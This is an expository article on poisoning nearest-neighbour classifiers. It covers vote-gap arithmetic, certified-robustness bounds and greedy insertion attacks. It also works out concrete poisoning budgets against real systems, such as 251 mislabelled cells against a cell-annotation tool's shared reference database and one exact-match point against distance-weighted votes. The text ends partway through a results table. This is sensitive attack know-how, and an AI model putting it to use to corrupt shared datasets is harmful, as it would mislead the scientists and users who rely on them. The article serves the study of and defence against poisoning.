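# Data poisoning of nearest-neighbour classifiers: how few corrupted training points can change predictions

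## How a nearest-neighbour classifier works and what an attacker can change

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new item by finding the most similar items in a stored collection and taking the most common label among them. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges introduced the method in 1951, and Thomas Cover developed it further in the 1960s. It remains one of the simplest methods in machine learning, with no parameters to fit and no training beyond storing labelled examples. Data poisoning means corrupting those examples so that later predictions go wrong. Because a nearest-neighbour classifier takes its predictions directly from the labels of stored examples, one can often work out exactly how few of them an attacker has to corrupt. In a neural network, the effect of one corrupted example is hard to trace because it passes through a long optimisation.

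### Distances, neighbours and votes

Every training example has a label and a list of numbers, called its features. The features of a photograph might be the brightness of its pixels, or a few hundred numbers that a neural network computes from them. Two examples are close if their features are similar. Ways to measure this include the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the sum of the absolute differences in each feature (ℓ1 distance), and the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows (cosine distance). The feature space is the space in which these distances are measured.

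Suppose a sheet of paper shows five training examples, two dots and three crosses, and one unlabelled input. This input is the target, because the attacker wants to change its predicted label. In order of distance from the target, the examples are a dot at 1 cm, a cross at 2 cm, a dot at 3 cm, and crosses at 4 and 5 cm.

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN) measures the distance from the target to every stored example, keeps the k closest, and predicts their most common label. With k = 1 the prediction is "dot". With k = 3 it is still "dot", by two votes to one. With k = 5 all the examples vote and the prediction becomes "cross", by three votes to two. The vote gap, the winner's votes minus the runner-up's, is one in each case.

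The radius-nearest-neighbour classifier (rNN) instead counts the votes of all examples within a fixed distance r of the target. At r = 3.5 cm, the dots win two to one. Where data are sparse, an rNN may have no voters, while a kNN always has k, however far away they are. If an attacker adds an example close to the target, an rNN gains a vote and keeps the existing ones, but a kNN also loses the vote of its previous k-th neighbour.

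Two training examples can tie for the last place among the k nearest neighbours if they are equally far from the target, and two labels can tie if they receive the same number of votes. With two labels, an odd k prevents tied votes, and implementations commonly break distance ties at random. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, break both kinds of tie deterministically, because randomness would make it harder to compare predictions before and after an attack. For distance ties, they rank training examples by a cryptographic hash of their features and label, and choose the higher-ranked example. For tied votes, they use a fixed order of labels, so that label 3 beats label 2. Their analysis gives each neighbour an equal vote, although some working systems give nearer neighbours more weight.

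Practitioners also have to choose k. A larger k reduces the effect of odd or mislabelled examples but blurs the boundary between classes. Practitioners often choose k by cross-validation. They split the training set into, say, ten parts, predict the labels of each part from the other nine with each candidate k, and pick the k with the fewest mistakes overall. They can also use a single held-out set. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) tries eight values of k between 1 and 51 and reports the one with the highest accuracy on validation images. Both methods use labelled data to choose k, so an attacker who can corrupt those data can change a prediction by changing k, without corrupting the neighbours of the input being classified.

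### Four ways to tamper with the training set

An attacker can insert examples, delete them, relabel them or alter their features. Any of these will do on the sheet of paper with k = 3, where the dots lead two to one:

- Insert a cross half a centimetre from the target. It takes a seat, the dot at 3 cm loses its own, and the crosses win two to one.
- Delete the dot at 1 cm. The cross at 4 cm moves up into the vote, with the same result.
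- Relabel the dot at 1 cm as a cross. Nothing moves, and the crosses win.
- Alter the features of the cross at 4 cm so that it lands at 1.5 cm. It displaces the dot at 3 cm and the crosses win again.

If the vote gap were wider, the attacker would have to corrupt more training examples. Inserted, relabelled and altered examples all count as poisons. An example is a clean-label poison if the attacker alters only its features and its label still looks right to a human, so checking the labels by eye will not find it.

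The four types of change require quite different access. Insertion requires only a way to contribute to the collection. Relabelling requires some control over the annotators or the file that stores their labels. Deletion requires access to the stored data, unless the attacker is withdrawing their own contributions.

An attacker's budget is the largest number of examples he can tamper with, and here the bookkeeping needs some care. Jia and colleagues measure the size of an attack as

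max(|D*|, |D|) − |D* ∩ D|,

where D is the clean training set, D* the poisoned one, and the last term the number of examples they share. Take 100 clean examples, delete two and insert three. The poisoned set has 101 members, of which 98 are original, so the size is 3 and not 5: a deletion paired with an insertion counts as one modification. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2023), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, give their attacker a narrower power. He inserts b examples, with features of his own choosing, and all of them carry the same label. So "a budget of ten" in one paper need not mean what it means in another. A guarantee against every kind of tampering also covers an attacker who can only insert, but a guarantee against insertion leaves deletion open.

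### What the attacker wants and what he knows

Some attackers want to change the predictions for particular inputs. Vartanian and colleagues give the example of an attacker with a collection of emails that she wants a filter to classify as "ham", or legitimate mail. They call such a collection the target pool and score an attack by how many of its members get the desired label, ignoring its effect on other people's mail. Other attackers want to lower overall accuracy. This is usually harder because they have to corrupt neighbourhoods throughout the feature space, not just around a few points, though a well-placed poisoned point can be near many targets at once.

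In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small visual pattern, to some training inputs and gives them a chosen label. The classifier then assigns that label to any later input with the same trigger, while its predictions on clean inputs do not change.

Poisoning is distinct from altering the input at prediction time, which has a much larger literature under the name "adversarial examples". *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) considers an attacker who cannot touch the training process but can change the input slightly, for example by defacing a stop sign so that a self-driving car classifies it as a yield sign. In feature space, that attacker moves the target towards examples of the wrong class, whereas a poisoner leaves the target where it is and places wrong-class examples near it. The 2017 paper measures safety by the robustness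 radius, the shortest distance from an input to another input that gets a different label. Safety against poisoning is measured by the number of poisoned examples needed to change the label, which the robustness radius does not determine. With k = 1, even an input far from any class boundary changes its label if the attacker places a single poisoned example of another class right beside it.

Most of this work assumes that the attacker knows a great deal. Vartanian and colleagues assume full knowledge of the training set, the value of k and the distance measure, and the 2017 paper makes a similar assumption for altered inputs. In demonstrations of attacks, this gives the attacker a partly unfair advantage, because an attack that needs the complete training set proves that a vulnerability exists but not that a stranger could exploit it.

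Assuming an informed attacker is the right choice for guarantees. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given budget changes a prediction. An ignorant attacker has the same possible attacks as an informed one, and although he is worse at choosing among them, he could still find the worst one by luck. Any protection against the informed attacker therefore also works against the ignorant one, and the defender does not need to keep anything secret. Relying on secrecy would be unwise anyway, because most of the relevant facts are public for at least one system now in use.

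### Where people use these classifiers now

Nearest-neighbour classifiers are now often used with pretrained encoders. These are neural networks, trained beforehand on a large collection, that turn an image, a sentence or a patch of satellite data into a list of numbers called an embedding. If the encoder puts similar things close together, a plain vote among neighbours works well, and Jia and colleagues note that its accuracy can then match that of neural networks. A new class can be added by storing some examples of it, without retraining. Poisoned examples also take effect as soon as they are stored.

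Several recent papers use nearest-neighbour methods. *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026) identifies plant species by combining a neural classifier's output with a weighted vote among the 20 nearest of 1.4 million labelled images. *Cross-modal learning for plankton recognition* (2026) compares each new sample with a gallery of labelled embeddings, and *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) uses kNN to detect AI-generated images and attribute them to a generator.

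Nearest-neighbour methods can also be used for routing, which means choosing which language model should answer a query. *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) retrieves the most similar past queries and, in one version, takes a majority vote among the models that did best on them. This matched and often beat much more elaborate learned routers. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) finds kNN among the leading methods on every benchmark it covers. The learned routers improved on kNN by at most 0.006 in concordance, a measure of how reliably a router ranks models that answer correctly above models that do not. Both results come from benchmarks, not commercial services, but they make it plausible that such services will use kNN, in which case poisoned data would change which model replies.

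Satellite mapping has gone further towards everyday use. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski et al., 2025) describes an encoder that summarises each 10-metre square of the Earth's land surface in 64 numbers. The paper tests it with kNN at k = 1 and k = 3, and with linear models, on training sets of one to 300 labelled examples per class. Google's tutorial for its mapping platform, *Supervised Classification with Satellite Embedding Dataset*, recommends kNN when there are very few labels. Its example maps mangroves on a stretch of the Kenyan coast from about ten hand-placed mangrove points, plus some for water and for everything else, and the result looks close to an established mangrove map. With so few examples, each one has a large effect on the predictions.

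In the tutorial the analyst places the points herself, so an outsider has no obvious way to tamper with them. Outsiders can have more influence when the labels come from another source. For a test on 39 genera of American trees, Brown and colleagues took labels from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, which pools species records from many contributors. Records from the same facility helped to train the encoder, so outsiders' data shaped the feature space as well as the labels.

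The best-documented case is in cell biology, where laboratories measure which genes are active in thousands of individual cells and then have to identify each cell's type. 10x Genomics, which sells instruments for these measurements, offers software that does this by nearest neighbours. The company's *Cell Ranger's Cell Annotation Algorithm* describes the procedure. The software reduces each cell's gene activity to a shorter list of numbers (512 for human cells, 128 for mouse cells), searches a reference collection for the 500 most similar cells, and assigns the most common cell type among them. The search is approximate, for speed, and may miss a few true neighbours. These numbers come from principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and not from a neural encoder. The company still labels the annotation feature a beta in *Algorithms for Cell Type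 Annotation*.

The reference cells come from CELLxGENE, a public database maintained by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Williams, Grab and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scRNA-seq Analysis*, describe its cell types as "community-annotated". An outsider can therefore look up the value of k, how the features are computed and the reference examples, which is most of what the theoretical attacker knows. Customers cannot yet supply their own reference collection, so they all depend on the shared one.

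The Human Cell Atlas' *Submitting Count Matrices and Tier 1 Metadata to CELLxGENE Discover* describes how a laboratory adds data to CELLxGENE. The laboratory first emails the curators a title, a description and a reference to its publication, or "not applicable" if it has none. Once the curators accept, the laboratory sends a file that includes its own cell-type label for each cell. The curators upload the file to a private collection for the laboratory to review, and the dataset can then become public. Submissions therefore need a curator's approval, unlike those made through a web form that anyone can fill in, and honest mislabelling is probably more common than sabotage.

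The Broad Institute's *New machine learning-based single-cell search engine makes cell annotation faster, more efficient*, an interview with the leader of the group that built the search engine, puts the database at close to 87 million cells from nearly 1,400 studies. That is about 62,000 cells per study on average, more than a hundred times the 500 that vote on any one prediction. Only cells near a target vote on its label, so an ordinary study comes nowhere near controlling the labels of other people's cells. But theorists measure the attacker's budget in examples, and each accepted submission to a database like this one adds tens of thousands of them on average.

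## How many corrupted points change one prediction

The number of corrupted points needed to change one prediction depends mainly on the vote gap between the leading label and its rival among the target's nearest neighbours. If label A leads label B, relabelling an A neighbour as B shrinks the gap by 2, because A loses a vote and B gains one. Inserting a B close to the target also shrinks the gap by 2 if it displaces an A, but leaves the gap unchanged if it displaces another B. Deleting an A neighbour shrinks the gap by 2 if the example that moves up is a B, and leaves it unchanged if that example is another A.

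With three or more labels, the example that leaves or moves up may carry a third label, and then the gap shrinks by 1.

### Ten neighbours, worked through

Suppose k = 7 and the ten training examples nearest the target lie 1 cm, 2 cm and so on up to 10 cm from it. Their labels, in that order, are A A B A A B A B A B. The nearest seven vote, and the classifier predicts A by five votes to two.

| Tampering | The seven voters, nearest first | A | B |
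|---|---|---|---|
| None | A A B A A B A | 5 | 2 |
| Relabel the A at 1 cm | B A B A A B A | 4 | 3 |
| Relabel the A at 2 cm as well | B B B A A B A | 3 | 4 |
| Insert one B at the target | B A A B A A B | 4 | 3 |
| Insert a second B | B B A A B A A | 4 | 3 |
| Insert a third B | B B B A A B A | 3 | 4 |
| Delete the A at 1 cm | A B A A B A B | 4 | 3 |
| Delete the A at 2 cm as well | B A A B A B A | 4 | 3 |
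| Delete the A at 4 cm as well | B A B A B A B | 3 | 4 |

Two relabellings are enough to change the prediction, but the attacker needs three insertions or three deletions. The second insertion replaces the B at 6 cm with another B, and the second deletion replaces one A with the A at 9 cm, so neither changes the vote count.

An attacker who alters features but not labels also needs three changes. Moving a distant B onto the target acts as an insertion, and moving an A neighbour far away acts as a deletion. Any two such moves leave B with only three of the seven votes. An attacker who can replace whole examples needs only two changes. Each replacement deletes an A neighbour and puts a B at the target, which switches one vote from A to B. Jia and colleagues count this deletion and insertion together as a single modification.

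### A guarantee for one prediction

Jia and colleagues prove a certificate that covers every mixture of these moves. Let a be the winning label, with s_a votes, and b the runner-up, with s_b. The prediction stays the same as long as the number of poisons is at most

⌈(s_a − s_b + I(a > b)) / 2⌉ − 1.

The half-brackets mean rounding up, and I(a > b) is 1 if a would win a tie against b and 0 if it would lose. In the example the gap is 3, so the formula gives 1 whichever label wins ties. One corrupted point of any kind cannot change the prediction, but the table shows that two can.

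An attack of size e inserts at most e examples and removes at most e, counting a relabelled example as one removal and one insertion. So at most e of the original voters drop out of the vote and at most e new ones join it. At worst, every voter that leaves had voted for a and every new one votes for b. Then a has at least s_a − e votes and b has at most s_b + e, so a leads by at least s_a − s_b − 2e. If this bound is above zero, or is exactly zero and the tie order favours a, then a still wins. Solving for e gives the formula. A third label cannot do better than the runner-up, b. If it trails b by one vote but wins ties that b would lose, the tie advantage at best cancels the missing vote.

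This argument applies to every kind of tampering, so the certificate holds against an attacker who combines insertion, deletion and relabelling. It is exact for an attacker who can relabel, because he can change the prediction by relabelling a's voters as b with just one more poison than the formula allows. It is conservative for an attacker who can only insert or only delete. In the ten-label example, it certifies the prediction against one poison, although such an attacker also fails with two.

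The vote gap can never exceed k, so the certificate can never exceed about half of k. A unanimous vote of seven is safe against three poisons. Jia and colleagues use k = 5,000 in most of their experiments, where even a unanimous vote is safe against 2,500 at most. (The share of a whole test set that such certificates cover, the certified accuracy, is a matter for a later section.)

The theorem takes k and the feature space as fixed, and it needs a fixed rule for breaking ties in distance, which software does not always have. The documentation for *KNeighborsClassifier* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine-learning library, warns that if the k-th and the next neighbour are equally far away but have different labels, the result depends on the order of the training data. Somebody could then change a prediction by reordering the file, without corrupting any points. Such ties are probably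 rare when the features are long lists of decimals from a neural encoder, and common when they are a few whole numbers.

### How many insertions always suffice

An attacker who can only insert examples can change the prediction to B for any odd k by putting (k + 1)/2 copies of a B example exactly at the target. These copies become the target's nearest neighbours and form a majority, whatever the labels of the other (k − 1)/2 neighbours. The attacker needs to know k and the target's features, but not the rest of the training set. The attack takes four copies for k = 7, three for scikit-learn's default of k = 5, and one for k = 1. If k is even, it takes k/2 + 1 copies to be sure of avoiding a tie. The attack also works with more than two labels, though fewer copies are often enough, because a label can then win with well under half the votes.

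An attacker who knows the training set can save some insertions by counting the B votes already present. In a procedure given by Vartanian and colleagues, the attacker lists the labels of the k nearest neighbours and changes them to B one at a time, from the farthest inwards, until B wins. The number of insertions needed is the number of places covered, including any that were already B. In the example, changing the label at 7 cm leaves B behind by four votes to three, the label at 6 cm is already B, and changing the label at 5 cm gives B the majority, so the attacker needs three insertions.

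The same procedure gives the region in which the inserted examples must fall. Here, all three must be closer to the target than its fifth neighbour, which is 5 cm away, but they can be anywhere inside that circle. This helps an attacker who cannot set features exactly. It also means that one example inserted where several targets' circles overlap can be used against all of them.

The cell-annotation software described earlier takes a vote among the 500 nearest reference cells, so 251 cells with the same false label would decide the type it assigns to a target cell. This holds if their gene activity is nearly the same as the target's, they reach the reference collection, and the approximate search finds them all. An average study in the database contributes enough cells that 251 is about 0.4% of its total. That number alone would not look unusual, though a curator might well notice that the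 cells were nearly identical.

### Fixed radii and weighted votes

In an rNN, an inserted example displaces no other neighbour, so it changes the gap by only 1. A deletion also changes the gap by 1, while a relabelling still changes it by 2. If the radius in the example is 7.5 cm, the same seven neighbours vote and A again leads by five to two. B wins after two relabellings, four insertions (six to five) or four deletions (two to one). Three insertions tie the vote at five all.

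The theorem of Jia and colleagues applies to rNN unchanged, since replacing an A voter with a B voter inside the circle still moves the gap by 2. But the number of insertions needed no longer has a ceiling. If 900 A examples and 100 B examples lie within the radius, an attacker must insert 801 B points to outvote A, whereas four are enough against a kNN with k = 7 at the same target. Where data are sparse, a few deletions could leave an rNN without voters. According to an older manual page for scikit-learn's *sklearn.neighbors.RadiusNeighborsClassifier*, the program then gives the input a label set in advance for outliers or, if nobody has set one, stops with an error.

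Weighting the votes changes the numbers far more. Both of scikit-learn's nearest-neighbour classifiers give every neighbour an equal vote by default, but can instead weight each vote by the inverse of its distance, so that a neighbour at 2 cm counts half as much as one at 1 cm. With this weighting, the A voters in the example have a total weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/7, or about 2.09, and the two B voters have 1/3 + 1/6, or 0.5. One relabelling is now enough to change the prediction, because relabelling the A at 1 cm leaves A with 1.09 and B with 1.5. One insertion is also enough, because a B added at 0.5 cm has a weight of 2 and pushes out the A at 7 cm, which leaves B ahead by 2.5 to 1.95. Changing the prediction by deletion alone still takes three deletions.

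| Fewest changes for B to win | Relabel | Insert | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN, equal votes | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| rNN with a radius of 7.5 cm, equal votes | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| kNN, votes weighted by inverse distance | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A single insertion can always win a weighted vote, however large k is, provided that no clean example coincides with the target. Its distance from the target has to be less than 1/(k − 1) of the nearest existing neighbour's distance, or a quarter of that distance for k = 5. An example exactly on the target would have an infinite weight, so the library gives training points at zero distance a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0, according to a comment in the source file *Base and mixin classes for nearest neighbors*. One poisoned example with the target's exact features then decides the vote alone, unless a clean training example has the same features.

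Weighting votes by distance gives nearer neighbours more influence, so an attacker who can place training points closest to the test input can decide its prediction. The certificate of Jia and colleagues assumes equal votes, so it does not cover distance-weighted classifiers.

### Random mistakes and chosen ones

Nearest-neighbour classifiers have a reputation for tolerating wrong labels. They deserve it when the mistakes are random. Suppose that all seven neighbours of a target are truly A, and that each label has independently a 10% chance of being wrong. The vote fails only if at least four of the seven are wrong, which has a probability of

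35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0027,

or 0.27%. An attacker who picks which four labels to flip succeeds every time. In a training set of 10,000 examples, roughly a thousand random mistakes would leave nearly all such votes intact, while four chosen ones break the vote he cares about.

A larger k widens the difference between random mistakes and deliberate flips. With 21 unanimous neighbours, the chance that random mistakes overturn the vote drops to about one in 740,000, some two thousand times lower than with seven. A test with random label noise would therefore make the larger vote look almost invulnerable, even though an attacker needs only eleven flips instead of four. Random mistakes do more damage where the vote is already close. In the ten-label example, the same 10% noise turns A's five-to-two win into a loss about 6.8% of the time.

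The theory of label noise explains why the random case is so mild. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels*, study two classes whose labels flip at random. Let η be the true probability that an input belongs to class 1, and η̂ the probability that its noisy label is 1. If both classes flip at the same rate τ, then

η̂ − 1/2 = (1 − 2τ)(η − 1/2).

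With τ = 10%, an input that belongs to class 1 with a probability of 90% has a noisy label of 1 with a probability of 82%. Noise moves every probability towards one half but never across it, so the more likely class stays more likely and a large enough vote will find it. Gao and colleagues prove that, as the training set grows and k grows more slowly, the error of kNN falls towards the best achievable level at the same rate as without noise. But where clean data would allow perfect prediction, the error of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule tends to τ, which is 10% in this example.

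If the two classes flip at different rates, plain kNN has a lasting bias. If 40% of class 1 labels flip to 0 and no class 0 labels flip, then η̂ is 0.6 × η, and an input needs a true probability of at least 83% before most of its neighbours carry the label 1. For inputs between 50% and 83%, the vote is wrong however many examples there are. Gao and colleagues propose a Robust kNN that estimates both flip rates and corrects the affected predictions, and they prove that it works if the rates are known. Reeve and Kabán (2019), in *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise*, remove that condition. They estimate the flip rates from the lowest and highest values of η̂ across the data, and shift the threshold for predicting class 1 from one half to (1 + p₀ − p₁)/2, where p₀ and p₁ are the flip rates of classes 0 and 1. In the example the new threshold is 0.3, which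 is the value of η̂ when η is one half. They show that, given some smoothness and some regions where the true label is nearly certain, this classifier learns as fast as is possible with clean labels, up to a logarithmic factor.

All these results assume that the chance of a label being flipped depends only on its class, not on where the example lies. A poisoner violates this assumption by flipping labels near the target. Four flips in 10,000 hardly change the flip rate of either class, so Robust kNN would leave its threshold about where it was, and the four wrong labels would still be clustered around the target. The flip-rate estimates also look vulnerable. They come from the extremes of η̂, so one tight cluster of examples all labelled 1 would probably push the estimate of p₁ to zero and remove half of the correction.

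### The smallest set of deletions

Unlike insertion, deletion has no upper bound, based on k alone, on the number of points needed to change a prediction. If a large number of the examples closest to the target are labelled A, the attacker has to delete them until enough B examples are among the k nearest neighbours to change the vote.

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, measure on real data how many training examples must be removed to change a prediction. They want to help people contest automated decisions by showing which training examples each decision depends on. They fine-tune a language model on a task, take the features it computes for each text, and let simpler classifiers, one of them a kNN with k = 5, make the predictions. For each test input, they then look for a small set of training examples whose removal changes the label.

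The search for kNN is greedy. It ranks all training examples by distance from the input and lists those with the predicted label. It removes the nearest example on this list, retakes the vote among the five nearest remaining training examples, and repeats until the label changes. The search requires no retraining, so it takes less than a second per input, even with about 549,000 training examples.

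Su and colleagues do not claim that the sets they find are the smallest possible, but for kNN with equal votes they are. After n deletions, the k voters all come from the first k + n examples on the original list. Among these, removing an example with the winning label always helps at least as much as removing any other, because it lowers the winner's count and no rival's. Removing the nearest winning-label examples therefore never takes more deletions than the best alternative. For two labels and an odd k, the number of deletions needed is the number of A examples closer to the target than the (k + 1)/2-th nearest B, minus (k − 1)/2. In the ten-label example, six As are closer than the fourth B, so the number is 6 − 3 = 3.

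For every test input, the search found a set of training examples whose deletion changed the predicted label, but these sets were large. The median was 211 deletions on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements with 6,980 training examples. By the formula, an input that needs 211 deletions has 213 examples with the winning label closer to it than the third example with the other label. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the median was 77.5 deletions. With the same k = 5, three well-placed insertions or three relabellings would always have been enough to change the label.

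| Median deletions to change a kNN prediction, k = 5 | Training examples | Deletions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6,980 | 211 | 3% |
| e-SNLI | 549,361 | 77.5 | 0.014% |

The fine-tuning probably accounts for much of this. Su and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on the same examples that later vote, and such training moves the features of examples with the same label closer together. They also kept the features fixed when they removed examples from the vote. If they had removed the examples before fine-tuning, the distances would have changed too, and the counts might have been higher or lower.

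### Two labels and a linear classifier

The smallest set of changes is much harder to find in most other models. A linear classifier divides the feature space with a single flat boundary, and every training example can influence where that boundary lies. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how many training labels an attacker must change before a linear classifier can give a target point the attacker's chosen label. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

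In their most striking example, changing the labels of two training images from 0 to 4, in a set of 1,404 images of the two digits, can make a linear classifier mistake a handwritten 0 for a 4. This is a weaker finding than the ten-label example, where relabelling two voters is certain to change the kNN's prediction. For the linear classifier, two relabellings guarantee only that some boundary fits all the relabelled data and puts the target on the wrong side. The owner's training procedure may well produce a different boundary.

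Gupta and colleagues tested how often changing labels still produces the wanted prediction after retraining. To get an upper bound on the number of labels that must be changed, they add many copies of the target with the wanted label, train a linear classifier, and count the original examples it gets wrong. For the digits, this averaged 10.79 labels, under 1% of the training set. When they relabelled those examples and retrained, the target received the wanted label only 17% of the time. For a set of movie reviews, the target received it 99% of the time, but the average was 1,758 labels out of 6,920. Their lower bound, found by splitting the data into parts and solving each part exactly, averages 0.03 for the digits, so the range for the true minimum is wide.

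Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, found the same gap between predicted and actual changes with logistic regression, a common linear classifier. They estimate how much relabelling each training example would move the predicted probability, then add up the largest effects until the label should change. Often this takes less than 2% of the training examples. In a case study on hate speech, they deliberately mislabelled 1,000 of 9,632 comments and found two wrong predictions that each depended on just one mislabelled comment. However, retraining confirmed the predicted change for only 39% to 87% of test inputs, depending on the data. For a kNN with fixed features and a single target, by contrast, one sorted list of distances gives the exact number of changes needed.

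## Choosing a few points that change many predictions

An attacker with many targets often needs fewer poisons than targets, because one poison can vote on several predictions. The attacker therefore chooses where to insert an example, or which stored example to relabel, so that it is among the nearest neighbours of as many targets as possible.

### Where one insertion reaches several targets

The region described earlier, where an inserted example counts against a target, is a ball around that target (a disc in the plane). For k = 1, its radius is the distance from the target to its nearest training example, and one insertion inside it is enough to change the prediction. Vartanian and colleagues use these balls to treat poisoning as a geometric problem, in which the best place for a single insertion is a point that lies in the most balls.

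Suppose k = 1 and three targets lie on a sheet of paper at P (0, 0), Q (6, 0) and R (3, 5), in centimetres. All the training examples are labelled A, and the attacker wants the targets classified as B. The nearest A to each target is 3.5 cm away, on the side facing away from the other two targets. The last column of the table gives the results when the nearest As are 3.2 cm away instead.

| Where the attacker inserts one B | Distance to P, Q, R (cm) | Predictions changed, discs of 3.5 cm | Predictions changed, discs of 3.2 cm |
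|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), on top of P | 0, 6, 5.8 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 0), halfway from P to Q | 3, 3, 5 | 2 | 2 |
| (1.5, 2.5), halfway from P to R | 2.9, 5.1, 2.9 | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 1.6), equally far from all three | 3.4, 3.4, 3.4 | 3 | 0 |

The best insertion is not especially close to any target, because it only has to be slightly closer than the target's previous nearest neighbour. With discs of 3.2 cm, each pair still overlaps but no point lies in all three, so one insertion can change at most two predictions. The position that had changed all three now changes none, so an attacker who misjudges the size of the discs by 3 mm can insert a point that has no effect.

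### Why the best point is hard to find

With three discs, one can find the best point by eye, but Vartanian and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, even with k = 1 and a single insertion. Their proof starts from a well-known NP-hard problem, finding the largest independent set in a graph. A graph is a set of vertices, some joined in pairs by edges, and an independent set is a group of vertices with no edge between any two of them. The proof turns any graph with d vertices into a collection of balls in d dimensions, with one coordinate per vertex.

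Each vertex i has a ball of radius r centred at distance r along the i-th axis. This ball touches the origin, and all its other points have a positive i-th coordinate. Each edge between i and j has a ball centred at −r on both the i-th and j-th axes. Its radius is slightly too small to reach the origin, so the i-th and j-th coordinates of every point in it have a negative sum. Any two of the balls for i, j and their edge overlap, but no point lies in all three, because the balls for i and j share only points where both coordinates are at least zero.

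Choosing a point therefore also chooses a set of vertices, with vertex i in the set if the point lies in the ball for i. To ensure that no edge has both endpoints in the set, the proof counts each edge ball d times by placing d identical targets there. A point outside one edge ball loses d from its score, which is more than any extra vertex balls could add. The best point thus lies in every edge ball and in as many vertex balls as the edges allow, and its score is d times the number of edges plus the size of the largest independent set.

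For three vertices in a row, 1–2–3, there are three vertex balls and two edge balls. Each edge ball counts three times, so the total is nine. The best point lies in eight of these. Its first and third coordinates are slightly positive and its second is more strongly negative, so it misses only the ball for vertex 2. Subtracting six for the edge balls leaves two, the size of the independent set {1, 3}.

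Finally, to obtain these balls from a classifier, the proof puts a target at the centre of each ball and a training example on its surface, on the side away from the origin. The distance from the target to its nearest neighbour then equals the ball's radius. A fast method for finding the best insertion would therefore also find the largest independent set of any graph.

The hardness depends on high dimension, because the construction uses one dimension per vertex. Crama, Hansen and Jaumard studied the same overlaps in 1995 for a marketing problem, in which a firm wants to position a new product so that it is closer than any existing product to the tastes of as many customers as possible. Their algorithm takes time proportional to n^(d+1) for n balls in d dimensions. For 50 balls in the plane, that is about 125,000 steps, which a computer can do quickly. For 50 balls in the 784 dimensions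 of a small greyscale image, the number of steps has more than 1,300 digits.

None of this protects anyone in practice, because NP-hardness means only that finding the best point is hard in the worst case, and a good point is usually enough for an attacker.

### Growing groups of balls

Vartanian and colleagues call their search for a good point CHOPPA. It builds groups of overlapping balls one size at a time, starting with single balls and moving on to pairs, triples and so on. If all the balls in a group share a point, so do the balls in every smaller group within it, so CHOPPA skips any group with a subgroup that has already failed. For each remaining group, a numerical solver looks for a common point. In the example with discs of 3.2 cm, all three pairs have a common point, so CHOPPA passes the triple to the solver, which finds no point common to all three discs.

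In the worst case, the search tests every subgroup of balls, and fifty identical balls have 2⁵⁰ subgroups, about a million billion. But the search records the best point found so far, so the attacker can stop when time runs out and use that point. The search scores each point by counting every ball that contains it, including balls outside the group being tested, so with fifty identical balls the first point already scores fifty.

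For larger budgets, the attacker repeats the search. He finds the best location, inserts as many copies there as the targets need, recomputes the balls and starts again until the budget is gone. If every search runs to completion, this greedy attack changes at least

(1/⌈k/2⌉) × (1 − 1/e)

of the number of predictions that the best possible attack with the same budget would change. For k = 1 that is 63%, for k = 5 it is 21% and for k = 7 about 16%.

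The 63% comes from a standard covering argument. Suppose the best attack with b insertions changes 100 predictions. At least one of those insertions must account for at least 100/b of them, and the greedy attack's first choice does at least as well. The same reasoning applies to the remaining changes, so each step closes at least 1/b of the remaining gap to 100. After b steps the gap is at most 100 × (1 − 1/b)^b, which is always less than 100/e, or about 37, so the greedy attack changes at least 63 predictions.

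The factor 1/⌈k/2⌉ appears because the greedy attack may put up to ⌈k/2⌉ copies in one place, and so reaches fewer places with the same budget. The three targets show how this can reduce the number of predictions it changes. Suppose k = 3, every voter is an A, and the second-nearest A to each target is 3.2 cm away, so that changing a target's prediction takes two Bs within its disc. With a budget of three, the greedy attack puts two Bs in the overlap of two discs and changes two predictions, but its third B changes nothing. Placing one B in each of the three pairwise overlaps instead puts two Bs in every target's disc and changes all three predictions.

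Vartanian and colleagues leave open whether there is a guarantee that does not shrink as k grows. They extend their own guarantee to searches that stop early. If each search finds a point at least β times as good as the best one, the 1 − 1/e in the guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−β). With β = 1/2, the guarantee for k = 1 is still 39%.

### What the insertion attack achieved

The first experiments used problems small enough for the search to find the best single insertion. Each problem had ten targets and between 8 and 128 training examples, all drawn at random from the same distribution. For Euclidean distance, the table gives the share of targets that received the label the attacker wanted after one insertion, averaged over the training-set sizes.

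| Dimensions | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed data | 27.2% | 36.8% | 53.2% | 83.4% | 100% |
| Uniformly distributed data | 27.0% | 34.2% | 54.4% | 83.6% | 100% |

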